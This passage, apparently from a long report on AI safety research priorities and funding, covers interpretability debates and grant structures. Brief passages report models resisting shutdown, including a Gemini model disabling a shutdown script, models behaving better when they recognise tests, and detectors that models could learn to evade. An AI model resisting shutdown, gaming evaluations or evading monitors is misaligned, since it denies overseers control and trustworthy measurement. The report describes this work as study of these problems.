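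Currie's conclusion only partly supports Wentworth, because an idea far from current work may be easy to try, and people can attack a very hard problem with familiar methods. Currie's argument supports a field that tries many different approaches, and moving everyone from interpretability to physics-style theory would only crowd a different area.

### Where the researchers are

Technical AI safety staff are unevenly divided among research areas. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that organisations active in technical safety had 604 full-time-equivalent staff. Its entries add up to 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 8 (1.3% of the total) in agent foundations. Another ten had worked on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical research the analysis lists as closed in 2024.

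The categories exaggerate the contrast a little. The analysis counts all 40 researchers listed for Anthropic as working on interpretability, although the company does other safety research. It also puts the 8 researchers at Timaeus in that category, although their work is highly mathematical. Adding Timaeus, the theorists at the Alignment Research Center and the independent researcher Steven Byrnes to agent foundations gives 21 people, still only about 3.5%. The numbers are also rough, because the analysis relies on team pages, LinkedIn, published work and finally intuition.

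Arb Research's estimates look similarly lopsided. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives 10 to 50 full-time equivalents for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. That is less than a tenth of its figure for the routine tuning of models' behaviour, but companies would pay for much of that tuning even if they didn't care about safety.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that over half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at the leading AI companies, though he gave no calculation. He worries that the field's views on how hard alignment is therefore depend on the companies' incentives. By headcount, the share at AI companies is 15% in the field growth analysis (90 of 604 people), but its author accepts that this may be too low. Using Glass.ai's higher count of company staff would raise the share to about 42%, though that count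 came six months later and may have included people who do no technical research.

People who know the field disagree just as much about the quality of its work. One reader of Wentworth's essay had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing tractable, legible or comfortable things. Another reader thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the larger problem, but expected researchers they didn't know to be substantially worse.

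Staff numbers can't show whether AI safety rewards tractable problems over important ones, because eight people working on an agenda could be plenty or far too few, depending on whether it can succeed and how important it is.

### How to tell selection, flinching and good judgement apart

A programme such as MATS could follow everyone it admits, including those who leave the field, and record what they first worked on, when they changed topic and whether a grant or job application had failed shortly before. If selection is the main cause, people on hard problems should leave the field more often than others, usually after months without results or when their money runs out. If people are flinching from hard problems, they should change topic much sooner, before they have learned why the problem is hard.

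A funder could also run an experiment with qualified applicants who want to work on hard problems, giving a random half five years' salary and the rest ordinary short grants. If the people with long grants stayed on their problems far more often, then insecurity had been causing others to leave. If both groups left at the same rate, longer funding would not be enough to keep them, and either flinching or good judgement would be a better explanation.

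Carol is hard to tell apart from a sensible researcher, because both may make the same choice and give the same reason. But a sensible researcher should be able to explain in detail what they tried and why it failed, as Alice could, while someone who turned away after a few seconds could not. Researchers could also write down at the start what would persuade them to give up and, if they later do, check whether it had happened.

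Even then, we would know only why people had left. Alice's departure shows both selection and good judgement, since Wentworth agrees that she was getting nowhere. To judge whether Bob's results were worth having, someone would have to check years later whether they had helped with the harder problems. If the results matter only for AI far more capable than today's, nobody may be able to check until such systems exist, and by then Bob will have spent much of his career on this work.

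## What did interpretability researchers do when they disagreed about ambition?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have argued publicly about whether their results were worthwhile. Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, decided that one of its best-known lines of work no longer justified the effort. Leo Gao of OpenAI knew of the same disappointing results but still thought the original goal was right. Nanda's team moved from a risky agenda to a safer one, the opposite of Turner's move in 2022.

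### Turning a network back into a program

A neural network's behaviour comes from its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little. One version of Google's Gemma 2 has about nine billion of them. The model represents each piece of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, and changes the list layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. Engineers can inspect every number, but they don't know what the numbers mean.

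To reverse engineer a whole neural network, researchers would have to explain it roughly as a programmer explains code. They would have to identify its features (the concepts its activations represent) and its circuits (the connections through which some features produce others), and show that nothing important was missing. If they then looked for signs that the network was deceiving people and found none, they could be confident that they had not missed any.

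The idea of understanding AI systems was attractive partly because it had seemed hopeless. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls that people assumed for decades that it was impossible, and he considers it extremely important. Interpretability also let people who wanted to work on safety do experimental science. In a comment under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, one defender called it the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic, blames its popularity partly on "genius worship" of Chris Olah, who pioneered the approach.

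### A tool that lost to a simpler one

Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have activations, so one number might rise for French text, legal citations and several other things. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate them. This is an additional network with a dictionary of patterns, sometimes more than 100,000, and it approximates each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

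$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a pattern in the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a fixed starting point. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding $x$ accurately and penalises it for each pattern it uses, so most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero. Researchers hope each pattern stands for one concept that people can recognise.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It found designs that rebuilt the activations more accurately with the same number of patterns, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

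The team then tried SAEs on the practical task of detecting users who wanted help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks.

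The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and treats a high total as a sign of harm. An SAE probe does the same with a few of the SAE's patterns. They expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn quirks of the training data.

Each probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on similar new ones and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE pattern couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 patterns could fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data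 closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The SAE was also losing information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations, the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. It ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with at most one in a thousand before.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the patterns that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such clues before the final test, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to find similar flaws in data.

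Several groups had looked for tasks where SAEs clearly beat simple methods and had found few. This worried Smith and colleagues more than their own result, which they did not think was enough to justify a change of direction. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's group wrote that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare them with, which was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". Nanda's team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs, though it kept using them to explore models, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

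### Google DeepMind chooses a safer goal

Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025 and described how Nanda's hopes for interpretability had changed from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", which is roughly a move from a risky agenda to a safer one.

The team set out its reasons that December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Complete reverse engineering still seemed far off. SAEs left large errors that showed no sign of going away, and networks partly compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. Many existing methods also struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools.

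Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways that people could previously only theorise about. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector, of the kind Turner had used, from one prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted it while the model was working. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood the model only very incompletely, and SAEs had not worked better than this simple subtraction.

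The DeepMind team therefore wants researchers to choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and to measure their progress towards it with proxy tasks on today's models. For example, if the goal is to discover hidden objectives in future systems, they can train a current model to have a hidden objective and see whether colleagues who haven't been told what it is can find it. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would persuade them that they were closer to the goal. They start with the methods that take the least effort, and try to learn within two weeks whether an idea is working.

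They used this approach when a Gemini model disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning instead of studying its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by instructions both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even after this clarification, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

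Google DeepMind's team answers "Maybe?" to the charge of giving up. It has given up on complete reverse engineering, but thinks its new approach is more likely to help make advanced AI safe. It denies that it had to prove itself useful to Google, and points out that people outside AI companies had recommended much the same approach. Researchers can misjudge how their employer influences them, but the SAE results would have been a good reason to change direction at a university too.

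Nanda's team also believes that interpretability researchers do more curiosity-driven science than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. Wentworth complained that streetlighting leads people to abandon hard problems too quickly, whereas Nanda's team thinks many of its colleagues stay with unproductive ideas too long.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao replied that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can quickly show that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects advanced AI to be very different from current models, and thinks someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

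Gao agrees that a field needs ways to measure progress, but wants to measure how good the explanations are. For example, if researchers think a feature represents French text, they can replace its real values with the ones their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. If they think they have found the whole circuit behind a behaviour, they can remove the influence of everything else and see whether the behaviour remains.

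Gao's evidence of progress comes from his team's work on circuit sparsity. The team trains new networks with far fewer connections, so that their circuits are easier to follow. A well-known 2022 paper explained how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The explanation needed more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Together these heads have over 1,500 channels, 64 in each, and the explanation left out another major part of the network. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. A person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

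The new circuits also passed a slightly stricter test. The researchers replaced all activity outside each circuit with its average over general text. The older work had used averages over examples of the task, which can preserve useful information about the task.

This is real progress, but the comparison is between different networks, and Gao's team built its network to be easy to understand. Gao guesses the techniques could be extended to existing models. Circuit sparsity itself cannot scale to the largest models, but he hopes that if researchers had a fully understood version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small 2018 language model, they would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2.

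Gao also describes an incentive problem. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time. But someone who spends a year meeting a stricter standard may end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one, and few people want to write a paper about that. He wants the field to give more recognition to rigour.

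One reader doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. A large model contains far more detail than a person can learn, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out anything elsewhere in the model that might change the answer. If Gao would settle for explanations that are only quite reliable, the reader saw little reason to call his approach ambitious. The reader still wanted people to work on most of these ideas, partly because they seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

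### Whether breakthroughs can pass a proxy task

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made the best-known objection to the pragmatic approach in a comment under the DeepMind post. He thinks researchers rarely have a theory of impact before they make the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. He worries that researchers who only consider work they expect to be useful within ten years will avoid the open-ended questions that lead to such discoveries.

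This is a good argument against demanding a theory of impact from everyone. It is weaker as advice about which curiosities to follow, because people remember Newton's mechanics and have forgotten most of the ideas that led nowhere, and Newton himself also spent years on alchemy. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected science may produce more of the greatest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how much.

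Rohin Shah, who leads the company's wider AI safety team, answered Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from partial improvements, and that several such approaches could make the difference between catastrophe and survival. Ngo said he was asking for work that tries to explain something fundamental about intelligence, which would let researchers know in advance whether a safety method would work. So they disagree partly about how much safety people can get from methods they don't fully understand. Wei Dai worried instead that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that made the problem urgent.

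Others object to judging interpretability by metrics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this drives out work aimed at understanding, and that researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". Work on circuit sparsity, for example, could be driven out this way. A circuit in a tiny, specially built network may explain a behaviour very well but not help with monitoring Gemini, so a funder who looked only at practical tasks would have little reason to support the work.

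The Google DeepMind team has a partial answer, which is to test understanding with a proxy task. Researchers who claim to know why a model behaves as it does can predict which small change to its instructions will stop the behaviour, then test that prediction. But the team insists that the prediction be about what the model does, not only about its features and circuits. Most of Gao's measurements would not meet this condition, which is probably the clearest difference between Gao and the team.

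The favourite example of Nanda's team, the work on Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, supports the team's method less than it first appears to. Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly to check a finding at the end. His group began by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was talking to real users. Researchers on another project he supervised worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found something interesting, and the project might have led nowhere if they had chosen a proxy task at the start. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover, and that most researchers have neither advantage.

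A proxy task can also mislead because of what today's models can't do. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. One reader expects this to fail once models are capable enough to notice the trick, and suggests testing it now on models trained to recognise it. The DeepMind team similarly warns about lie detectors that catch only open admissions.

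Pragmatic tools might also fail if developers used them to train models. A model rewarded whenever a detector finds nothing suspicious might learn to evade the detector. One supporter of Gao's approach thinks a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers fix the cause of the problem. He counts an agenda as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, a standard that nobody could apply to a two-week experiment.

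### Results from 2026

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, further supports the DeepMind team's doubts about its old measurements. The researchers created artificial data in which they knew every true feature. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Language models may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows why better reconstruction was poor evidence of better understanding.

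Other researchers have kept working on activation oracles, language models trained to answer plain questions about another model's activations. A January post, *Reading Between the Layers*, reports that the oracles perform better on new tasks when they can use several layers at once.

Supporters of full understanding have gone back to very small networks. *AlgZoo*, published in January, is a collection of networks that nobody had yet explained, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The Gemma model in the SAE experiment is about six million times larger. Supporters can treat the small networks as a manageable place to start, but sceptics can reasonably ask how long it will take to explain the larger models. The agenda is also still attracting ideas from other sciences; in June, the organisers of a workshop on statistical physics for ambitious interpretability published a retrospective.

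None of this settles the disagreement. The SAE results weaken the case for one tool, but Gao's circuits don't depend on it. The pragmatic approach has produced useful results sooner, as its supporters expected, but its methods haven't yet been tested on the much more capable systems they are meant for.

### Leaving with a team and leaving alone

Daniel Tan had reached a similar conclusion a year before Nanda's team announced its change of direction, but he was at a very different stage of his career. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) describes how he became convinced that circuits built from SAE features would finally explain language models end to end. He built a tool for visualising these circuits at a hackathon, then extended the method in the training phase of Nanda's stream at MATS. The project showed some promise, but he mainly concluded that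 existing SAEs might not be good enough. He also looked for the circuits that make a small Gemma model refuse requests, and found little of interest.

After six months he had not got very far, and he was not sure how much of that was his own fault. He mentions a lack of good mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and "mediocre research taste". He thinks the biggest problem was motivation, because he wanted to know about models' goals and beliefs and didn't much enjoy improving the mathematical tools. He also thought the field's best methods gave at most an incomplete picture and might be misleading.

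Nanda's team had similar doubts but could investigate them with several researchers, a lot of computing power and a direct comparison. A beginner who fails can't easily tell whether the agenda was weak or they lacked the skills. When the DeepMind post appeared, Tan commented that he had felt much the same but had struggled to make the argument concrete.

The timing was also harder for Tan than for Nanda's team. He left in December 2024, when outsiders were becoming more optimistic about interpretability and new companies were trying to turn it into products. He felt he might be leaving just as the field was about to become interesting. If leaving was a mistake, he would miss the rewards of work he had already begun to learn. Nanda's team published its December statement after several groups had reported disappointing results, and months after making its own negative findings public.

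Nanda had more to lose in one sense, because people associated his name with the agenda. Hendrycks thanked him for explaining the change openly and remarked that "Most people pivot quietly". But Nanda kept his job and his team, and could set the team's new priorities. Google DeepMind argues that its researchers' skills transfer well to the new problems, and doesn't mind whether people still call the work mechanistic interpretability. Research on changing topic would probably class this as a short move, which usually harms a career less. Even the failure of SAEs led to a conference paper that Nanda co-wrote. Joshua Engels, who also co-wrote it, was a primary contributor to work by Nanda's team by June 2026, so publishing a negative result doesn't seem to have hurt him.

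Tan had no team to redirect, but he had a place at MATS from January 2025 with Owain Evans, whose experiments on how language models reason he admired. Within two months he was a lead author on *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that a model trained to write insecure code could behave badly in unrelated conversations. It became one of the most discussed safety papers of the year, and Nanda's team later listed preventing this effect among its examples of a good proxy task. Tan could not have counted on that success when he left, and six months of inconclusive work would have been a poor basis for a grant application if Evans had not already accepted him.

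## Who bears the cost when a risky agenda fails, and what reduces it?

Unlike Daniel Tan, who already had a place at MATS, most people who give up on an agenda have nothing else lined up. How much the failure hurts them depends largely on who pays them, for how long, and what that employer or funder wants to see before paying them again.

### Two years without results

Researchers at AI companies have the most money to fall back on. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised safety research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares, and they pay the salary whether or not an experiment works. But a manager can end a slow project long before two years are up, so the researcher's income is more secure than the research agenda. Non-profits usually pay less, though they too can move someone from a failed project to another.

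A tenured professor can't easily lose the job, but tenure secures less funding than outsiders may think. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, an essay on research funding, explains that American universities usually pay nine months of a professor's salary and leave grants to cover the rest, along with equipment and assistants. A theorist who needs only time can manage without grants, but a professor who wants to train models needs them. The professor's students risk more than the professor does, because they need publications to get their next job. A doctoral stipend is small but lasts several years, so a student can get through two years without results and notice the harm to their career only after graduating.

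Independent researchers who live on grants have the least protection. For years many of them applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, then part of the grantmaker EA Funds. Since 2017 the fund has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. At the $5,000 a month that rmoehn received, an average grant would last about eight months. Two years would cost $120,000, nearly three average grants.

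Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund approved half of the applications that it didn't reject at first glance. If a researcher without results had the same chance every time, they would have a one in eight chance of getting three grants in a row. The real odds could be better, since people can apply elsewhere or ask for more money in a single application, or worse, since a second application without results is less attractive than a first.

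The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers wrote that some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, were legally complicated and took a disproportionate amount of time. This had begun to affect which applications the manager would consider.

EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which it wants to be "tolerant of failure". It expects most grants to achieve little and a few great successes to make up for the rest. A typical grant will be below $150,000, so one grant could cover two years of modest living. But the fund opened with about $1 million, enough for eight people at rmoehn's rate, and it particularly wants to help new organisations get started. EA Funds recognises that applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a doctorate.

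### What funders want to see

The field as a whole has plenty of money. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. But it is harder to find a funder who will pay one person to work on one uncertain idea for several years.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* comes fairly close. The programme asks for a proposal of no more than 250 words and accepts that an applicant's plans may be "uncertain or even unlikely to work out", as long as the applicant has thought about them critically and in some detail. But apart from degrees, its examples mostly last three to six months. In one, a recent physics PhD spends six months learning machine learning and doing interpretability projects. Six months is long enough to join an established agenda but not to find out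 whether a new theory of agency is any good. The longest career break among the examples is a one-year sabbatical for a professor who wants to explore AI safety and has a job to go back to.

The programme lets people change their minds. Bryce Cai, a former start-up founder, planned to spend his grant on introductory projects in several areas, including interpretability. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered him an internship, he dropped the plan with the funder's support, and he now works there full-time. He thinks he would have made the move several months later without the grant. Coefficient Giving chose him as a success story and doesn't say how many grantees found no job.

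The Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in 2025, offers much larger grants of up to £1 million. Its first round gave more than £27 million to about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. Some of the questions it wants answered are very open, including several in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* research agenda on which the institute's staff know of no earlier work.

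But the first round had more than 800 applications, and fewer than one in thirteen succeeded. According to UK AISI, assessors judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team. The innovation criterion favours risky agendas, but feasibility and actionability often count against them. Applicants also can't count on a second round. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised one, but according to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely this year.

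Smaller funders often rely on people they trust. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI can't evaluate many applications, so it considers only researchers whom experts have nominated. On Manifund, a platform where individuals give away other donors' money, many of the largest recent grants were between $5,000 and $100,000. Paul Christiano, who funded rmoehn, looked for people whom ordinary funders might miss. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals, he wrote that he expected to fund topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning or researchers with unusual backgrounds. He could do this because he could judge the work himself.

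MATS also depends on personal judgement. Coefficient Giving's team mentors fellows in grantmaking there, and a fellow's work depends partly on their technical skill, strategic thinking and comfort in public. Someone could have all three after two years on a failed agenda, but would still have to persuade a mentor of that without the usual papers.

### A failure at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how an organisation can survive a failure that puts some of its staff out of work. It had worked mainly on agent foundations since 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to what it later described as an engineering-heavy set of new directions. It hoped to find a basis for AI, other than the training methods behind today's networks, that people could understand and align from the start.

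In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stopped publishing much of its research by default, out of concern that others might misuse it, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This did not deter donors. In its fundraiser at the end of 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had doubled its research team in two years and asked for another $1 million to keep growing.

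The project ended a year later. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a mistaken theory. They were also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

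MIRI lost little income after this unusually frank admission. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then awarded it another $563,000. MIRI expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, about as much as before, and decided not to hold a winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans.

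Some researchers tried to rescue the old project, some explored new ones, and others left because MIRI was giving up the work that suited them best. Those who had also done public work were probably in a better position. Evan Hubinger, who published a long series of papers and posts while at MIRI, went on to lead a team at Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris now runs Redwood Research. Someone whose best work was undisclosed would have had little to show an employer except a former colleague's recommendation.

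The secrecy also made the failure less useful to everyone else. Outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three possible explanations is right, and may spend years repeating the attempt. Some of MIRI's published work has lasted. In 2020 MIRI singled out Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses it can consider. Five years later, UK AISI's research agenda cited her more recent work in a question about guarantees for agents that could run on real hardware.

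MIRI spent the next few years looking for another approach, then largely gave up on technical solutions and turned to policy and public communication. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024), its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. One reader of the update called the change rational and humble, but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could do such different work.

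MIRI hired some other people. Its Technical Governance Team now includes Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer who learned machine learning on a Coefficient Giving transition grant. Yudkowsky and Soares also reached far more readers than before with their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI could use its reputation, donors and well-known leaders for a new purpose, but few of the people who left in 2020 had anything comparable.

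### Scientists who could afford to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work, but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success. The agency gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not gotten good results before the money ran out. He got them within four years. The reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize.

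Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, suspect that few scientists would have taken this gamble. They wanted to know whether more scientists take risks when failure has milder consequences. Manso had argued in an earlier theoretical paper that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, does roughly that. It usually appoints scientists for five years and lets them change projects freely. The first review is lenient, and a scientist who loses the appointment gets two more years of declining support. NIH grants were typically shorter, paid for a particular project and were hard to renew without results.

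Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH funding. The prize winners were fairly secure. One of the prizes paid $60,000 a year for four years on top of a university job, which is better than almost any independent AI safety researcher can expect.

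The two groups still differed at the start. On average, the Howard Hughes scientists had already published 8.5 papers in the most cited 1%, and the prize winners 3.7. So the researchers estimated each person's chance $p$ of getting an appointment from their publications, NIH funding, type of laboratory and other characteristics. They left out four Howard Hughes scientists who had no equal among the prize winners and 45 prize winners with very little chance of appointment. They then gave each remaining prize winner a weight proportional to

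$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, a prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance has a weight of about 0.11. The comparison therefore depends mostly on prize winners who resembled Howard Hughes investigators. In their preferred analysis, Azoulay and colleagues compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

Judging by the comparison, the Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, with 55% more in the most cited 5% and 97% more in the most cited 1%. They also had 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the scientists were pursuing riskier research.

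The flops are weaker evidence than they seem, because scientists who publish more papers usually have more bad ones. Using the same method for both, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that total output rose by about 25% and flops by 31% to 37%, so the share of papers that flopped rose only slightly. Changes in what the scientists studied are perhaps a better sign. The keyword overlap between their earlier and later papers was about 10% lower than the prize winners'. They moved a little further from their old work and still had more hits, so the pivot penalty may be smaller for people with time and money.

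The two groups produced similar amounts of work for about three years after the appointments, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. Some interviewees had waited until their first renewal before trying anything very different. If AI safety researchers need as long, a grant of six months or even two years will end well before the benefit appears.

### How much of this was the funding

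Nintil's essay is mostly a critique of this study, and its main objection is that Howard Hughes's judges may have recognised talent that the data didn't show. Howard Hughes interviewed candidates and read their work, whereas the statistical comparison used a few measurable characteristics, which by one measure explained only 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. If the judges did see more, many of the prize winners who looked equally good on paper had just had a few lucky years, and their later work would fall back while the appointees continued to do well. A simpler comparison of each group before and after the appointments gives an increase of about 44% in top papers, less than half the study's preferred estimate.

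Azoulay and colleagues admit that they can't rule out this explanation. They also found that Howard Hughes scientists published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The study compares packages of money, time, freedom and expert advice, so it doesn't show how much any one of them would help without the others. Everyone in the study was already exceptional. The institute looked for scientists who had published a hit paper without their former mentor, so this kind of protection goes to people who already have a track record.

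The NIH has a similar scheme, the Pioneer Award, which supports a scientist for up to five years. An evaluation compared 35 winners with other groups, including finalists who had narrowly missed out. It counted citations and had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers. By Nintil's reading, the winners did about as well as Howard Hughes scientists and better than the finalists, who did better than similar scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The comparison with finalists is fairer, although they had slightly weaker records than the winners to begin with. The NIH would have got more citations in total by spending the same money on a larger number of ordinary grants.

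Of the 21 winners who answered questions for an earlier evaluation, six thought their project had failed and seven had changed their plans. About 80% of the unsuccessful applicants pursued at least part of their idea with other grants or no funding. Risky work therefore doesn't always need special funding, but these applicants mostly had laboratories and salaries. An independent researcher who doesn't get a grant may have to take another job.

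### Lotteries and prizes

Some funders now reject the weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this with some exploratory grants for about a decade, and the British Academy with small grants since 2022. The case for lotteries is based on research, mentioned by Nintil, which found that bad proposals are easier to identify than the best ones.

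If UK AISI had chosen its 60 winners by lottery from the 101 proposals on its shortlist, each would have had a 59% chance. A strange but competent project that reached the shortlist would have had the same chance as a conventional one. Losing would also be less damaging, because an applicant could truthfully blame luck. A funder could later compare winners with losers who differed only by chance, a comparison that Azoulay and colleagues lacked. There is little evidence so far that lotteries lead to better research, and they don't help a winner whose money runs out before the work is finished.

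UK AISI relied on expert reviewers and a moderation board instead. Lightcone Commons, which is to distribute most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, also relies on judgement but doesn't require evaluators to agree. They rank the projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to trust and how much. An unusual project can therefore get money if it impresses one evaluator and a generous donor trusts that evaluator, even if the others dislike it. The first round is expected to give away between $15 million and $25 million. Individuals can apply, and further rounds should follow about every three months.

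Prizes for finished work provide the long-term reward in Manso's theory but not the tolerance of early failure. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. This was a good way to get many people to think about a hard problem for a few weeks, and because nobody had a solution, entrants could win with a promising proposal. But a researcher can't live for two years on the chance of winning $20,000, and a much larger prize would still mainly attract people who have savings or a salary.

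### Paying people to stop

An exit grant would pay a researcher for some months after they abandon an agenda, so they could learn something else and look for work. The best example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's two years of declining support, although no study has separated its effect from that of the rest of the package.

Exit grants could settle a disagreement about when funders should stop paying. Nintil describes a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that scientists decide what to propose, and that few will propose a slow project if they expect the funder to end it early. An exit grant would let the funder end a project early while the researcher still has an income. It might also help researchers admit sooner that an idea isn't working. Turner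 suspects that he clung to his old approaches until he had another reason for hope, and researchers whose income depends on an agenda have even more reason to cling to it.

I know of no AI safety funder that offers exit grants as a standard part of its awards. Coefficient Giving's transition programme could act as one, since it accepts people who already work in the field. But they have to compete with newcomers for the money, so they can't count on it when deciding whether to start a risky agenda.

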